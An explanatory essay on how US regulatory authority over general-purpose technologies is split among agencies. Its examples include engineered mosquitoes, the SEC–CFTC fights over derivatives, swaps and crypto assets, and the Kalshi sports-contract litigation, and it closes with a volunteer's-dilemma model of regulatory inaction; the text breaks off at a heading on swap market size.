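# Coordination failures when many regulators each govern part of a general-purpose technology

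## How authority over one technology is divided among regulators

Most regulation applies to a kind of product, a line of business or a type of firm, so a technology used in many of them tends to have several regulators and nobody in charge of the whole. A small example is the engineered mosquito developed by the British company Oxitec, which mates with wild mosquitoes and leaves offspring that die young. In 2009 Oxitec began asking which American agency had to approve it. Officials at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) said theirs did. Oxitec applied in March 2010 and, as the public broadcaster WSIU reported, waited 18 months to learn that it should try the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA reviewed a proposed trial in the Florida Keys as a test of a new animal drug. A third agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued the permit that let Oxitec release mosquitoes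 in Florida and Texas, and later proposed to extend it (EPA 2021).

### Technologies that belong to no sector

Economists call a technology general-purpose if many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in the 1990s. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet as examples. Derivatives fit the definition loosely. They are contracts whose value depends on some other price or event, not machines, but farmers, banks, insurers and energy companies all use them, and they raise much the same question about who should govern them.

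Statutes rarely regulate a technology across sectors. Legislators write them for drugs, pesticides or banks, usually after something has gone wrong in that field. When a new technique is used in all of these fields, each existing law applies to the uses that resemble its original subject.

Oxitec also engineered a pink bollworm, a moth that damages cotton. Much as with its mosquito, the plan was to release insects that would compete with wild ones for mates, so that the next generation would shrink. But the bollworm is a plant pest, and plant pests are regulated by a branch of USDA, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service. According to *Scientific Standards and the Regulation of Genetically Modified Insects*, that service approved 14 field trials with pink bollworms from 2001 onwards. Oxitec's mosquito, *Aedes aegypti*, spreads dengue but is not a plant pest, so it lacked the trigger,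 meaning the legal fact that brings a product under an agency's rules. Aldrich (2016), in *The Rise of the Mutants*, notes that authority over a biotechnology product in the United States depends on its proposed use and can pass to another agency when that use changes.

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gave it by statute. Its jurisdiction is the products, firms or activities over which a law gives it power. If the agency acts outside its jurisdiction, the people or firms affected can sue, and a court can overturn the decision.

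Much of this division depends on how laws define their terms. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, "drug" includes not only medicines but anything other than food that is meant to affect the structure or "any function" of the body of a person or animal. In 2009 FDA officials applied this definition to engineered animals, reasoning that the inserted DNA is a drug because it changes how the animal's body works. Meghani and Kuzma (2017) explain in *Regulating animals with gene drive systems* that, on this reading, the agency regulates the altered DNA and not the animal as a whole.

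That interpretation brought a new class of products under FDA's authority, but the agency could consider only the questions that drug law allows. Most of the public comments on the draft policy opposed engineered animals, many of them on moral or economic grounds. FDA officials replied that these matters were "largely outside the scope of FDA's authority", since the statute has them judge whether a drug is safe and effective. Meghani and Kuzma doubt that the agency's risk assessments were as free of values as its officials claimed. They may well be right, but the statute would still give officials no basis for rejecting a safe and effective drug because the public disliked engineered animals.

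The boundary between FDA and EPA illustrates how far agencies can shift jurisdiction without new legislation. The federal pesticide statute defines a pesticide as a substance intended to prevent, destroy, repel or mitigate a pest. Anything that kills a mosquito also affects the functions of its body, so before 1975 one product could be both a pesticide and an animal drug. That year Congress ended the overlap by excluding new animal drugs from the definition of a pesticide. Taken literally, the amendment could have given FDA authority over many ordinary insecticides, but EPA continued to register them. FDA (2017) adopted a reading that matched this practice, stating in nonbinding guidance that its definition of a drug does not cover products intended to reduce mosquito populations. FDA kept authority over products intended to stop a mosquito from carrying a virus.

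Officials can interpret the wording of their laws, sometimes boldly, and can cede jurisdiction to one another. But neither agency could have claimed authority over the mosquito just because someone ought to regulate it.

### Three dimensions of authority

Camacho and Glicksman (2021) argue in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* that framing the legislator's choice as one between a single agency and many conflates three separate choices.

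- **Centralised or decentralised.** A few bodies may hold the authority, or many. The scale applies to the agencies of one national government as well as to the split between Washington and the states.
- **Overlapping or distinct.** Two bodies may have power over the same matter, or each may have a matter of its own.
- **Coordinated or independent.** Agencies may have to deal with one another before they act, through anything from a duty to share information to a mutual veto, or they may act alone.

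A position on one scale does not determine the position on the others. For example, sovereign states have distinct powers and still coordinate by treaty, while two agencies with identical powers may hardly communicate.

Reformers who confuse overlapping authority with decentralised authority can choose a remedy that doesn't fit their complaint. *Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2013) discusses President Obama's 2012 proposal to merge six business and trade agencies into one department, which the White House justified by pointing to overlapping responsibilities and poor coordination. The new department would have had four divisions, including one for small business and one for statistics, and either might have claimed responsibility for small-business statistics. Congress could have dealt with the overlap more directly by keeping the six agencies and giving each a separate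 task. A merger might still have helped, because one secretary can resolve disputes between divisions, but the overlap would have remained inside the department.

The right arrangement may also vary by function, such as gathering information, writing rules or enforcing them. For American food safety, Camacho and Glicksman favour centralised data collection, because scattered records make it hard to trace an outbreak to its source. They would leave analysis to several agencies, whose staff may draw different conclusions from the same data. Pollution law already uses different arrangements for different functions. EPA leads in setting standards, though states can usually adopt stricter ones. States handle most permits, and both EPA and the states enforce the rules.

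Considering what agencies do also changes what counts as overlap. An agency that collects figures on small firms does not overlap with one that writes rules for them, even though both have "small business" in their remit. These distinctions help describe choices more than they explain which choices work, and Camacho and Glicksman acknowledge that good empirical evidence on the trade-offs is still lacking.

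### Overlaps, gaps and shared regulatory space

Jurisdictions overlap when two or more agencies have power over the same matter. For instance, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the antitrust laws. Freeman and Rossi (2012) point out in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that this duplication is incomplete, because the department can bring criminal cases, while the FTC tends to seek orders about future conduct. Congress can rule out overlap by granting one agency exclusive jurisdiction, which shuts all others out of the same matter. The 1975 amendment did something close to this when it excluded new animal drugs from EPA's pesticide powers.

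A gap exists when no agency has power over a matter, or when no agency with that power uses it. GloFish are aquarium fish that glow because they carry a gene from a jellyfish or sea anemone. In 2003 FDA officials declined to regulate their sale as pets, reasoning that nobody eats them and that they seemed no riskier to the environment than ordinary aquarium fish. Advocacy groups sued to make the agency regulate the fish but lost, according to Aldrich. This kind of gap need not be a failure, because officials had considered the risk and thought it small. That is very different from a gap in which every agency assumes another is watching the risk.

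In his 2011 State of the Union address, Obama joked that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department is in charge of them in salt water. By that account, the departments' powers neither overlap nor leave a gap, but what Interior allows in the river affects the fish that Commerce manages at sea. Freeman and Rossi use the term "shared regulatory space" for a problem whose parts belong to several agencies, whether or not their powers overlap.

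They prefer the term to "redundancy", the older word, because redundancy suggests plain duplication and so hides several quite different relationships:

| Relationship between agencies | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, same matter | Justice Department and FTC in antitrust | Duplicated effort, conflicting enforcement policy |
| Same purpose, different products | USDA oversees meat, poultry and processed eggs; FDA oversees almost all other food | Inconsistent standards, with no agency responsible for the whole |
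| Different missions, forced to cooperate | Border police and wildlife officials on the same federal land | Agencies working against one another |
| Consent of all required | A power line that crosses federal land | Any one agency can block the project |

Fifteen federal agencies have some part in food safety. A 2008 review of the system by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found inconsistent oversight and poor coordination.

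### Why legislatures divide authority

Freeman and Rossi collect a number of explanations for these arrangements, some a good deal more flattering to Congress than others.

The least flattering explanation for divided authority is that it benefits members of Congress. Each congressional committee oversees particular agencies, and its members gain when those agencies can help their constituents. Whenever Congress considers a new power, each committee wants a share of it for its own agency. In 2009 Collin Peterson, chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, insisted that a climate bill give USDA, rather than EPA, the job of certifying which agricultural emissions would count as offsets in carbon trading. Dividing authority also lets members take credit for popular decisions and blame unpopular ones on an agency they do not oversee.

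Dividing authority can also be necessary to reach a political deal. To show how, Freeman and Rossi adapt a model by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, in which the House, the Senate and the President must all prefer a new policy to the existing one. Their version has two policy goals, but this simplified example uses a single scale with invented numbers. Suppose that emission standards for cars run from 0 (lax) to 10 (strict) and now stand at 2. The Senate's ideal is 5, the President's 6 and the House's 7. Each will accept only a result closer to its ideal than 2 is. The Senate will therefore accept anything between 2 and 8. The other two would also accept everything in that range, so it is the range of possible deals.

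EPA alone would set the standard at 9, and the Senate would reject it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates fuel economy and is assumed here to be more lenient toward carmakers, would set it at 1, and all three would reject it. If the law makes the two agencies act together and they meet halfway, the standard is 5 and everyone can vote for it. A new agency with moderate views would achieve the same result, but creating one would cost money and disrupt existing agencies. The model explains why lawmakers might choose to divide authority, but it does not show that the agencies will meet halfway, and Freeman and Rossi do not claim that it does.

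Many divisions of authority develop without anyone designing them. Each Congress adds powers to those that earlier ones granted, without much idea of how they will interact, and courts add more. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court interpreted the Clean Air Act as giving EPA authority over greenhouse gases. A car's carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns, so the ruling gave EPA largely the same engineering problem as the highway safety agency. Freeman and Rossi observe that such a history may produce a regime that nobody would vote for again, even though members of Congress voted for each of its parts.

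Finally, Congress may want its agencies to compete. Agencies that compete over a problem produce more information about it, and each has some reason to expose the other's mistakes, so legislators don't have to supervise them as closely. For example, a Coast Guard inspector might catch a fault on an offshore rig that the drilling regulator had missed. An industry that wants to capture its regulators also has to capture two agencies instead of one. A Congress at odds with the President may also divide authority because that makes the agencies harder for the White House to direct.

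Freeman and Rossi do not test these explanations against one another, and any given case may involve several. For general-purpose technologies, the accumulation of laws probably explains most of the initial division. The drug statute dates from 1938 and the pesticide statute from 1947, both long before engineered mosquitoes existed. Committee interests do more to explain why the division persists. Committees are slow to surrender oversight, agencies fight for their budgets, and the groups that benefit from an agency defend it. How a division arose also affects how easily it can be repaired, since legislators who divided authority by accident have less reason to resist coordination than those who did so to serve their constituents.

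Nine agencies recur in the American history of derivatives, biotechnology and the internet. Each began with a narrower task.

| Agency | Established | Original task |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1934 | Trading in securities such as shares and bonds, and what their issuers tell investors |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 1974 | Trading in futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later sale |
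| Federal Reserve | 1913 | The supply of money and credit, and the banks that belong to its system |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | 1989 | Savings and loan associations, which lend mainly for homes; merged into another bank regulator under a 2010 law |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1906 | Adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1970 | Pollution of air, water and land, and pesticides |
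| Department of Agriculture (USDA) | 1862 | Support for farming; later also plant pests, animal disease and the safety of meat |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 1934 | Interstate and foreign communication by wire and radio |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 1914 | Unfair methods of competition; from 1938 also deception of consumers |

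## Disputes over definitions: when is a contract a security or a future?

The SEC regulates securities and the CFTC regulates futures, so when a contract has features of both, it is unclear which agency has authority over it. Exchanges have kept inventing such contracts since about 1980. Each time, people have disagreed about whether the contract was a security or a future, even when they agreed about how it worked.

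### Securities, futures and options

Judge Frank Easterbrook defined these terms plainly in the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1989), a federal appeals court ruling on one such contract. A security is, roughly, a stake in a common venture whose value is uncertain. When a company issues shares, for example, it receives money to invest and its shareholders receive a claim on its profits. A future is a standardised promise to buy or sell something on a fixed date. The buyer of an option pays a fee, called the premium, for the right but not the duty to trade at a price fixed in advance.

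Easterbrook illustrated futures with orange juice. A buyer promises to pay $1.00 a gallon for 1,000 gallons at a later date. If the market price has risen to $1.50 by then, the seller will usually pay the buyer the $500 difference instead of delivering the juice. If the price has dropped to 60 cents, the buyer owes the seller $400. To add a hypothetical comparison, suppose the buyer had instead paid a $50 premium for an option to buy the same juice at $1.10. At $1.50, the option would bring in $400, for a profit of $350. At 60 cents, the buyer would let it lapse and lose only the $50.

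Options are hard to divide between the SEC, which regulates securities, and the CFTC, which regulates futures. Securities usually raise capital, while futures let people shift the risk that a price will change. An option on a company's shares resembles a future because it raises no money for the company, but its value depends on a security. Traders can also combine options to imitate a future. If a trader buys the right to buy juice at $1.00 and sells someone else the right to sell the trader juice at $1.00, the trader will gain or lose the same amount, premiums aside, as someone who bought a juice future at that price.

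### The 1974 grant of exclusive jurisdiction

Until 1974, the Department of Agriculture supervised futures trading, but its authority covered only listed farm products. Congress then created the CFTC and widened the definition of "commodity" to include all "services, rights, and interests" in which people trade futures or someday might, as well as every good except onions, whose futures it had banned in 1958. Nearly anything became a commodity once someone traded futures in it, so the agency's jurisdiction depended on what counted as a future.

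Congress did not define a futures contract. The statute refers to a "contract of sale of a commodity for future delivery", and its only guidance on what that meant was an exclusion for ordinary sales in which the parties postpone delivery. Wendy Gramm (1989), then chairman of the CFTC, told two senators that the rest of the meaning had to come from legislative history, court decisions and agency interpretations.

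The wider definition also covered shares and bonds, which the SEC already regulated. The Department of Justice's 1990 *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* describes how Congress responded. The House bill contained a clause protecting the SEC's jurisdiction, and its drafters expected the two agencies' powers to overlap outside the futures exchanges. Senators wanted no overlap, so they put the words "except as hereinabove provided" in front of the clause, which then no longer protected the SEC's jurisdiction where futures were concerned. Congress adopted the Senate version, and the two chambers' joint report stated that the CFTC's jurisdiction "supersedes State as well as Federal agencies".

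Congress had not defined "future," but if a contract was one, only the Commodity Futures Trading Commission could regulate it, even if it was also a security.

### Mortgage options and the Shad-Johnson Accord

The first big test involved options on mortgage-backed certificates. The Government National Mortgage Association (GNMA), a federal body, guaranteed certificates that passed the payments from pools of mortgages on to investors. Because the value of these certificates moved with interest rates, investors began trading options on them as a hedge. In 1980 both agencies claimed jurisdiction over the options. SEC officials argued that the certificates were securities and that an option on a security is also a security. CFTC officials argued that options on financial instruments fell under their own statute and that, since their jurisdiction was exclusive, the SEC had none. When the SEC let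 a securities exchange trade the options anyway, the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, challenged the decision in the Seventh Circuit.

While the judges were considering the case, the two chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, agreed that whichever agency regulated an underlying instrument would also regulate options on it. The SEC would take options on securities and on stock indexes, and the CFTC would take futures on broad stock indexes and options on those futures. SEC staff called this the Shad-Johnson Agreement, CFTC staff called it the Johnson-Shad Agreement, and Easterbrook later called it "the Accord" to avoid offending either agency.

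In 1982 the Seventh Circuit refused to apply the agreement between the SEC and the CFTC, holding that agencies could not alter their jurisdiction by mutual agreement. Under the statute as written, the court found, the mortgage options were both securities and futures, so the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction prevailed. The ruling shows a limit on settlements like the one FDA and EPA reached over mosquitoes. Officials can adopt compatible readings of their own statutes, but their agreement does not bind a judge who reads those statutes differently.

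Congress then enacted the Accord almost word for word in late 1982, and the Supreme Court vacated the Seventh Circuit's ruling as moot. The settlement divided some products oddly. The SEC had jurisdiction over foreign-currency options traded on national securities exchanges, and the CFTC had jurisdiction over the rest. More importantly, Congress kept the rule that had decided the mortgage case. The CFTC still had sole jurisdiction over a contract that was both a security and a future, unless it was an option on a security.

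### Index participations

In February 1988 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC for permission to trade a new contract, the index participation. The American Stock Exchange and the Chicago Board Options Exchange soon proposed their own versions.

The contract followed a stock index such as the Standard & Poor's 500, which tracks the prices of 500 companies' shares. The buyer paid roughly the current value of the index in cash and could cash out on set days, generally four times a year. The seller, who did not have to own any of the shares, promised to pay the value of the index on the day the buyer cashed out. Until then, the seller also paid the buyer a quarterly sum matching the dividends on the shares. In Gramm's example, the buyer pays $1,000 and the seller deposits $500 as collateral. If the index falls by half, the buyer gets $500 back, while the seller recovers the deposit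 and makes a $500 profit.

To the buyer, the contract looked like shares without voting rights. The buyer paid the full price up front, received something like dividends, and could use the contract as collateral for a loan, and it had no expiry date. To the seller, it looked like an index future, because both involve a promise to pay the value of the index on a set day. The cash-out days were also the days on which the main index futures expired.

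The SEC approved index participations in April 1989, and trading began in May. It ruled that they were securities and could not be futures, because they lacked two essential features of futures. These were "futurity", meaning that the parties settle the value at a later date, and "bilateral obligation", meaning that both sides still have something to perform. The Chicago futures exchanges sued with the CFTC's support. Easterbrook observed that they were complaining about the SEC's failure to "throttle three competitors", not about their own regulation.

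He worked through the possible labels in turn:

1. **Stock.** A share is a claim on the profits of the company that issued it. An index participation had no issuer, only a seller on the other side. Still, Congress had defined "security" broadly enough to include rights based on the value of an index, so the SEC had some basis for its label.
2. **Future.** The SEC was wrong about futurity, because the buyer generally had to wait for a cash-out day to collect the full value. It was right that the obligation was one-sided, since the buyer had already paid. But another appeals court had treated prepaid gasoline contracts as futures in 1982, so a contract could be a future without that feature.
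3. **Option on a security.** This label would have given the SEC sole jurisdiction. The American Stock Exchange argued that an index participation was an option with a very large premium and a purchase price of zero. By that logic, Easterbrook replied, anyone who pays cash for a car and drives it away has bought an option.

The index participation had some features of a security and some of a future, but not all the features of either. "Neither characterization can be called wrong," the judge concluded. If each agency had some leeway in interpreting its own statute, the contract was both a security and a future. The 1974 exclusivity rule then gave the CFTC jurisdiction over it, and the court set aside the SEC's approval.

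SEC lawyers had argued partly that the product was useful and that calling it a future would eliminate it, because no futures exchange had offered to trade it. Easterbrook did not think that a product's fate could determine what kind of product it was. At the hearing, he and his colleagues also asked whether the CFTC could have approved the same contract in 1987, before the SEC was involved. The SEC's lawyer said that it could have, but that it could not do so in 1989 because the SEC had by then asserted jurisdiction. The judges found nothing in either statute that gave jurisdiction to whichever agency acted first.

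The futures exchanges objected with a hypothetical "wheat index participation", identical in design but based on wheat prices. It would not be a future under the SEC's tests, and it would hardly be a security either, so neither agency could permit it. The SEC's attempt to protect its own jurisdiction would have created a gap in the regulation of commodity contracts.

The reasoning is hard to fault, but it does not suggest that the CFTC was the better regulator for index participations. Easterbrook said that was not for a court to judge. SEC officials wanted the Supreme Court to hear the case, but the Justice Department, which represents federal agencies there, explained the SEC's objections and sided with the CFTC. The SEC believed that uncertainty had already discouraged new products. The department accepted that this was possible but thought hard evidence "difficult to come by", and the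 ruling stood.

### Will every new instrument reopen the dispute?

Easterbrook wrote that the quarrel over options "will be played out -- is being played out -- about each new instrument". Investors want combinations of risk and return that they cannot already buy, so a new product is valuable largely because it differs from existing ones. Financial designers therefore always have a reason to work at the borders of legal categories. He thought only a merger of the agencies or a clean division of their functions could stop these disputes, and he doubted that a clean division was possible.

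The SEC favoured something close to a merger. It had repeatedly asked Congress for power over every product based on securities, which would have left the CFTC with commodities. The CFTC replied that having two regulators gives an inventor two routes to market, because either agency can approve a version of the product within its domain.

Index participations don't fit that reply well, because one agency approved them and the other's exclusive jurisdiction then shut them down. A second route is open only to inventors who can redesign their product to fit it, but they often can. In 1993, for example, the American Stock Exchange listed a fund that actually held the shares in the Standard & Poor's 500 and traded like a single stock, which gave buyers much of what index participations had offered. Firms can also use redesign for regulatory arbitrage, shaping a product to reach the more lenient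 agency. Whether two routes are a benefit therefore depends on why the first agency would have refused.

### Swaps and crypto assets

In 2010, Congress also divided authority over swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments that depend on a price, rate or event. Swaps had grown largely outside both agencies' rules before the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act added them to the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, except for "security-based swaps", which went to the SEC. A swap is security-based if it depends on a single security or loan, on a narrow index of securities, or on an event at one company that directly affects its finances. One test of a narrow index is whether it contains nine or fewer securities. A "mixed swap" has elements of both kinds and comes under both agencies.

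| Contract | Regulator | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Option on a share or a stock index | SEC | 1982 |
| Future on wheat | CFTC | 1974 |
| Future on a broad stock index, or an option on that future | CFTC | 1982 |
| Swap that pays out if one company defaults | SEC | 2010 |
| Swap that pays out on defaults across a broad index of companies | CFTC | 2010 |

The drafters of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, having learned from the 1974 law that created the CFTC, wrote a long, six-part definition of "swap" and told the CFTC and SEC to define the term further together. In 2012 the agencies used that power to exclude certain consumer transactions.

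The SEC and CFTC were still clarifying the boundary between their jurisdictions in 2026. On 17 March, six days after signing a memorandum of understanding, they issued a joint interpretation that sorted crypto assets into classes and explained how securities law applies to them. *U.S. CFTC, SEC Enter Into Historic Memorandum of Understanding, Joint Harmonization Initiative*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes this degree of cooperation as unusual. In June the agencies asked for public comment on the swap definitions. The topics included mixed swaps, exclusions from the definition, novel products and "jurisdictional and interpretive questions" (Ervine, 2026, *SEC and CFTC Announce Joint Requests for Public Comment on Security-based Swaps*).

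Easterbrook was right that new instruments would keep reopening the question of definition. His expectation of "continual conflict" between the agencies fits 2026 less well, since they were answering the question together. Their cooperation depends on who is in charge, because a joint interpretation does not change the statutes and later commissioners can withdraw it.

### Prediction markets

The most heated dispute over the 2010 definition is between the CFTC and the states. Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC has licensed since 2020, sells event contracts, which pay buyers according to whether something happens, such as an earthquake striking a certain city by a certain date. In January 2025 Kalshi began offering contracts on sports, which made up over 90 per cent of its trades that year. It did not need permission first, because a licensed exchange can certify that a new contract complies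 with the law and list it the next business day.

Nevada and New Jersey regulate sports betting, as other states do, and both ordered Kalshi to stop offering sports contracts. Kalshi sued, combining the 2010 definition with the 1974 rule to argue that sports contracts are swaps, that the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps traded on a licensed exchange, and that state gambling laws therefore cannot apply.

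Under one part of the definition, a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, Judge Porter (2026) held for a divided Third Circuit that a football result easily qualifies, because it affects sponsors, advertisers and television networks. New Jersey objected that bingo would then qualify too. Porter answered that the SEC and the CFTC could jointly exclude such far-fetched cases.

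In August the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*. Judges Nelson and Lee (2026) concluded that the contracts were sports bets and so were not swaps. Nelson's opinion for the court also relied on the CFTC's regulations, which prohibited exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming. Lee agreed with the result but was less sure that Congress itself had barred such contracts. He read one provision as leaving the choice to the CFTC, but saw no need to decide the question while the regulation stood.

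Both rulings concerned preliminary injunctions, so the judges were assessing who was likely to win and not giving a final answer. Two more appeals courts have since sided with states:

- In September the Sixth Circuit ruled unanimously that sports contracts are not swaps and that federal commodities law would not protect them from state gambling law in any case, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*.
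- In November the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 for Maryland, according to Halvorsen (2026), in *Fourth Circuit backs Maryland against Kalshi in markets case*.

Porter relied on "except as hereinabove provided", a phrase that senators added in 1974 to limit the SEC, to hold that the clause does not preserve state power over swaps either. A lawyer for Ohio argued in the Sixth Circuit that exclusive jurisdiction shuts out other federal regulators but not the states, InGame reported. The 1974 joint report counts against that reading because it expressly names state agencies. But the report concerned futures trading and came decades before Congress added swaps, and the disagreement is partly about whether a bet on a game belongs in that field.

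The CFTC's position has changed. In 2024 it proposed rules specifying which event contracts were contrary to the public interest, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that represents Nevada in the litigation. The commission withdrew them in February 2026, citing the litigation over its jurisdiction. By October it was suing Utah to stop the state from enforcing gambling law against Kalshi. A day later Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026).

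That month 39 states and the District of Columbia urged the Supreme Court to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*, 2026). On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule amending the gaming regulation the Ninth Circuit had relied on (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The change could weaken one ground of that court's decision, though not its view that sports bets fall outside the definition of a swap. Kalshi has since asked the Supreme Court to reject New Jersey's petition, arguing that lower courts should consider the new rules first (Tupikova, *Kalshi Tells Supreme Court New Jersey Petition Is Premature*, 2026).

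This dispute goes beyond Easterbrook's prediction, which concerned two federal agencies. In 1974 Congress left the decisive term undefined, and the agencies fought over what it covered. In 2010 Congress wrote a long definition to regulate financial swaps, but the added wording gave lawyers more to argue about, and within 15 years an exchange was relying on the definition to offer bets on football in states that had not licensed them.

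### Who decides now that Chevron is gone

In 1989 federal courts followed *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The doctrine worked poorly when two agencies disagreed about the boundary between their jurisdictions. Easterbrook said the logical course was to defer to the agency, then asked, "But which agency?" He assumed that both deserved some deference and used the exclusivity rule to decide between them.

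The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They may give weight to an agency's reasoning if it persuades them, but they can no longer defer to the agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

A judge ruling on index participations today would have to decide whether the contract was a future and whether it was a security, and could not simply find both agencies' labels acceptable. Both answers could still be yes, because one contract can meet both definitions, and the CFTC would then win for the same reason as in 1989. But an agency can no longer expand its jurisdiction by adopting a broad but defensible reading of its own statute.

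The change also affects agencies that agree with each other. Under *Chevron*, a joint interpretation like the one on crypto assets would have had a better chance of surviving a challenge. Judges may now find it persuasive, especially where an agency has given up jurisdiction, but they can reject it. Joint rules about swaps are more secure, because the Court in *Loper Bright* recognised that Congress can expressly authorise agencies to define a term, and Congress gave the SEC and the CFTC that power over "swap" in 2010. Judges would still check that a rule stayed within that power.

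The Ninth Circuit held that it could decide for itself what a swap is, and that Nevada did not first have to challenge the CFTC's handling of the contracts. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, another law firm's briefing, lists among the open questions how much weight the CFTC's interpretations carry after *Loper Bright*. For now, each appeals court's reading applies only in its own region. In October, two associations of gaming regulators complained to the Supreme Court that state law does not apply to a Kalshi contract in New Jersey but does apply to the same contract elsewhere (Tupikova, 2026, *Gaming Regulator Groups Urge the Supreme Court to Hear New Jersey's Kalshi*).

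## Why several regulators can leave a risk to no one: the growth of swaps

Agencies that share a field may compete to regulate some parts of it and leave the rest to one another. In 1989 the SEC and the CFTC were in court over index participations, a product that had barely begun to trade, but neither was trying to regulate swaps, a far larger market.

### The regulatory commons

The law professor William Buzbee offered an explanation for this kind of neglect in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). The name comes from the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders who share a pasture overgraze it because each keeps the profit from an extra animal while all bear the damage. Regulators who share a problem have a similar reason to do too little about it. An agency that takes on the problem must pay for the work from its own budget and makes enemies, while many of the benefits go to people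 it does not answer to.

Urban sprawl is one of Buzbee's examples. Towns control zoning, states build roads, and federal agencies pay for highways and regulate exhaust fumes. Any of them could do something about sprawl, but none has primary responsibility for it, and no town's boundaries match the area in which people live and commute. If one town restricts building, developers may simply move to the next. The town also earns little credit, because most of the people who benefit vote elsewhere. If it does nothing, drivers stuck in traffic can blame several other governments.

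The argument is weaker where one agency has been designated to lead, because voters and legislators then know whom to hold responsible. It is also weaker where an organised group rewards whichever agency acts. The theory therefore fits best where a problem is technical, few voters have heard of it, and the firms involved would resist regulation, all of which was true of swaps before 2008.

Buzbee's argument is mainly about gaps of inaction, in which agencies could act but do not. Only a legislature can close a legal gap, in which agencies lack the power to act, but an agency head can start to close a gap of inaction by assigning staff to the problem.

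### An illustration: the volunteer's dilemma

A simple game shows how agencies can all fail to act even when each wants someone to. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everybody. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) gives the example of commuters who pass a broken traffic signal. One phone call would get it repaired, but each driver may assume that another has already called.

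Suppose that *n* agencies could each deal with a risk. Each gains *b* if any of them acts, and an agency that acts also pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every agency acts with the same probability, set so that none can do better by changing its own behaviour. The calculation runs as follows:

1. An agency that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. An agency that holds back gets *b* if at least one of the others acts, and nothing if none does.
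3. The two choices are worth the same only if the chance that all the others hold back is *c*/*b*.
4. If each agency holds back with probability *q*, then *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* hold back is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If acting costs half of what each agency gains, *c*/*b* is 0.5:

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts | Chance that no one acts |
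|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

A sole agency always acts, because *b* is larger than *c*. Adding a second agency raises the chance that no one acts by more than adding the next eight does. As the number grows beyond two, each agency still faces a 50 per cent chance that all the others will hold back, but it becomes less likely to act itself.

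People in experiments do not reliably behave this way. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, which contradicts the theory. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) describes this pattern as typical of such research.

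In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) ran the game once with 648 people, in groups of 3 to about 100. Each member stood to gain 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8 euros. Every group of 15 or more had a volunteer. In groups of three where volunteering cost 5 euros, 31 per cent of people volunteered and 67 per cent of groups had a volunteer, both close to the theoretical prediction. Groups of three are a better guide to financial regulators than groups of 100, but students making a single decision about a few euros are weak evidence of how regulators behave, whatever the group size.

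The game also assumes that the agencies are identical, decide at the same time without talking, and can each solve the whole problem alone. Real agencies have different powers and costs, and they have years to talk to one another. Diekmann noted that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can communicate freely. Some agencies also want the work. In an experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, between 15 and 36 per cent of people chose to help a stranger at the first opportunity, although others in the group could have done it. The share depended on the cost of helping and on whether they would get public recognition. An agency that wants to extend its jurisdiction might likewise act without waiting for the others.

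The table is therefore an illustration, not an estimate of how often regulators fail to act. It also leaves out part of Buzbee's argument. If an agency gets so little credit that *b* falls below *c*, it will do nothing even when it is the only regulator.

### How large the swap market became

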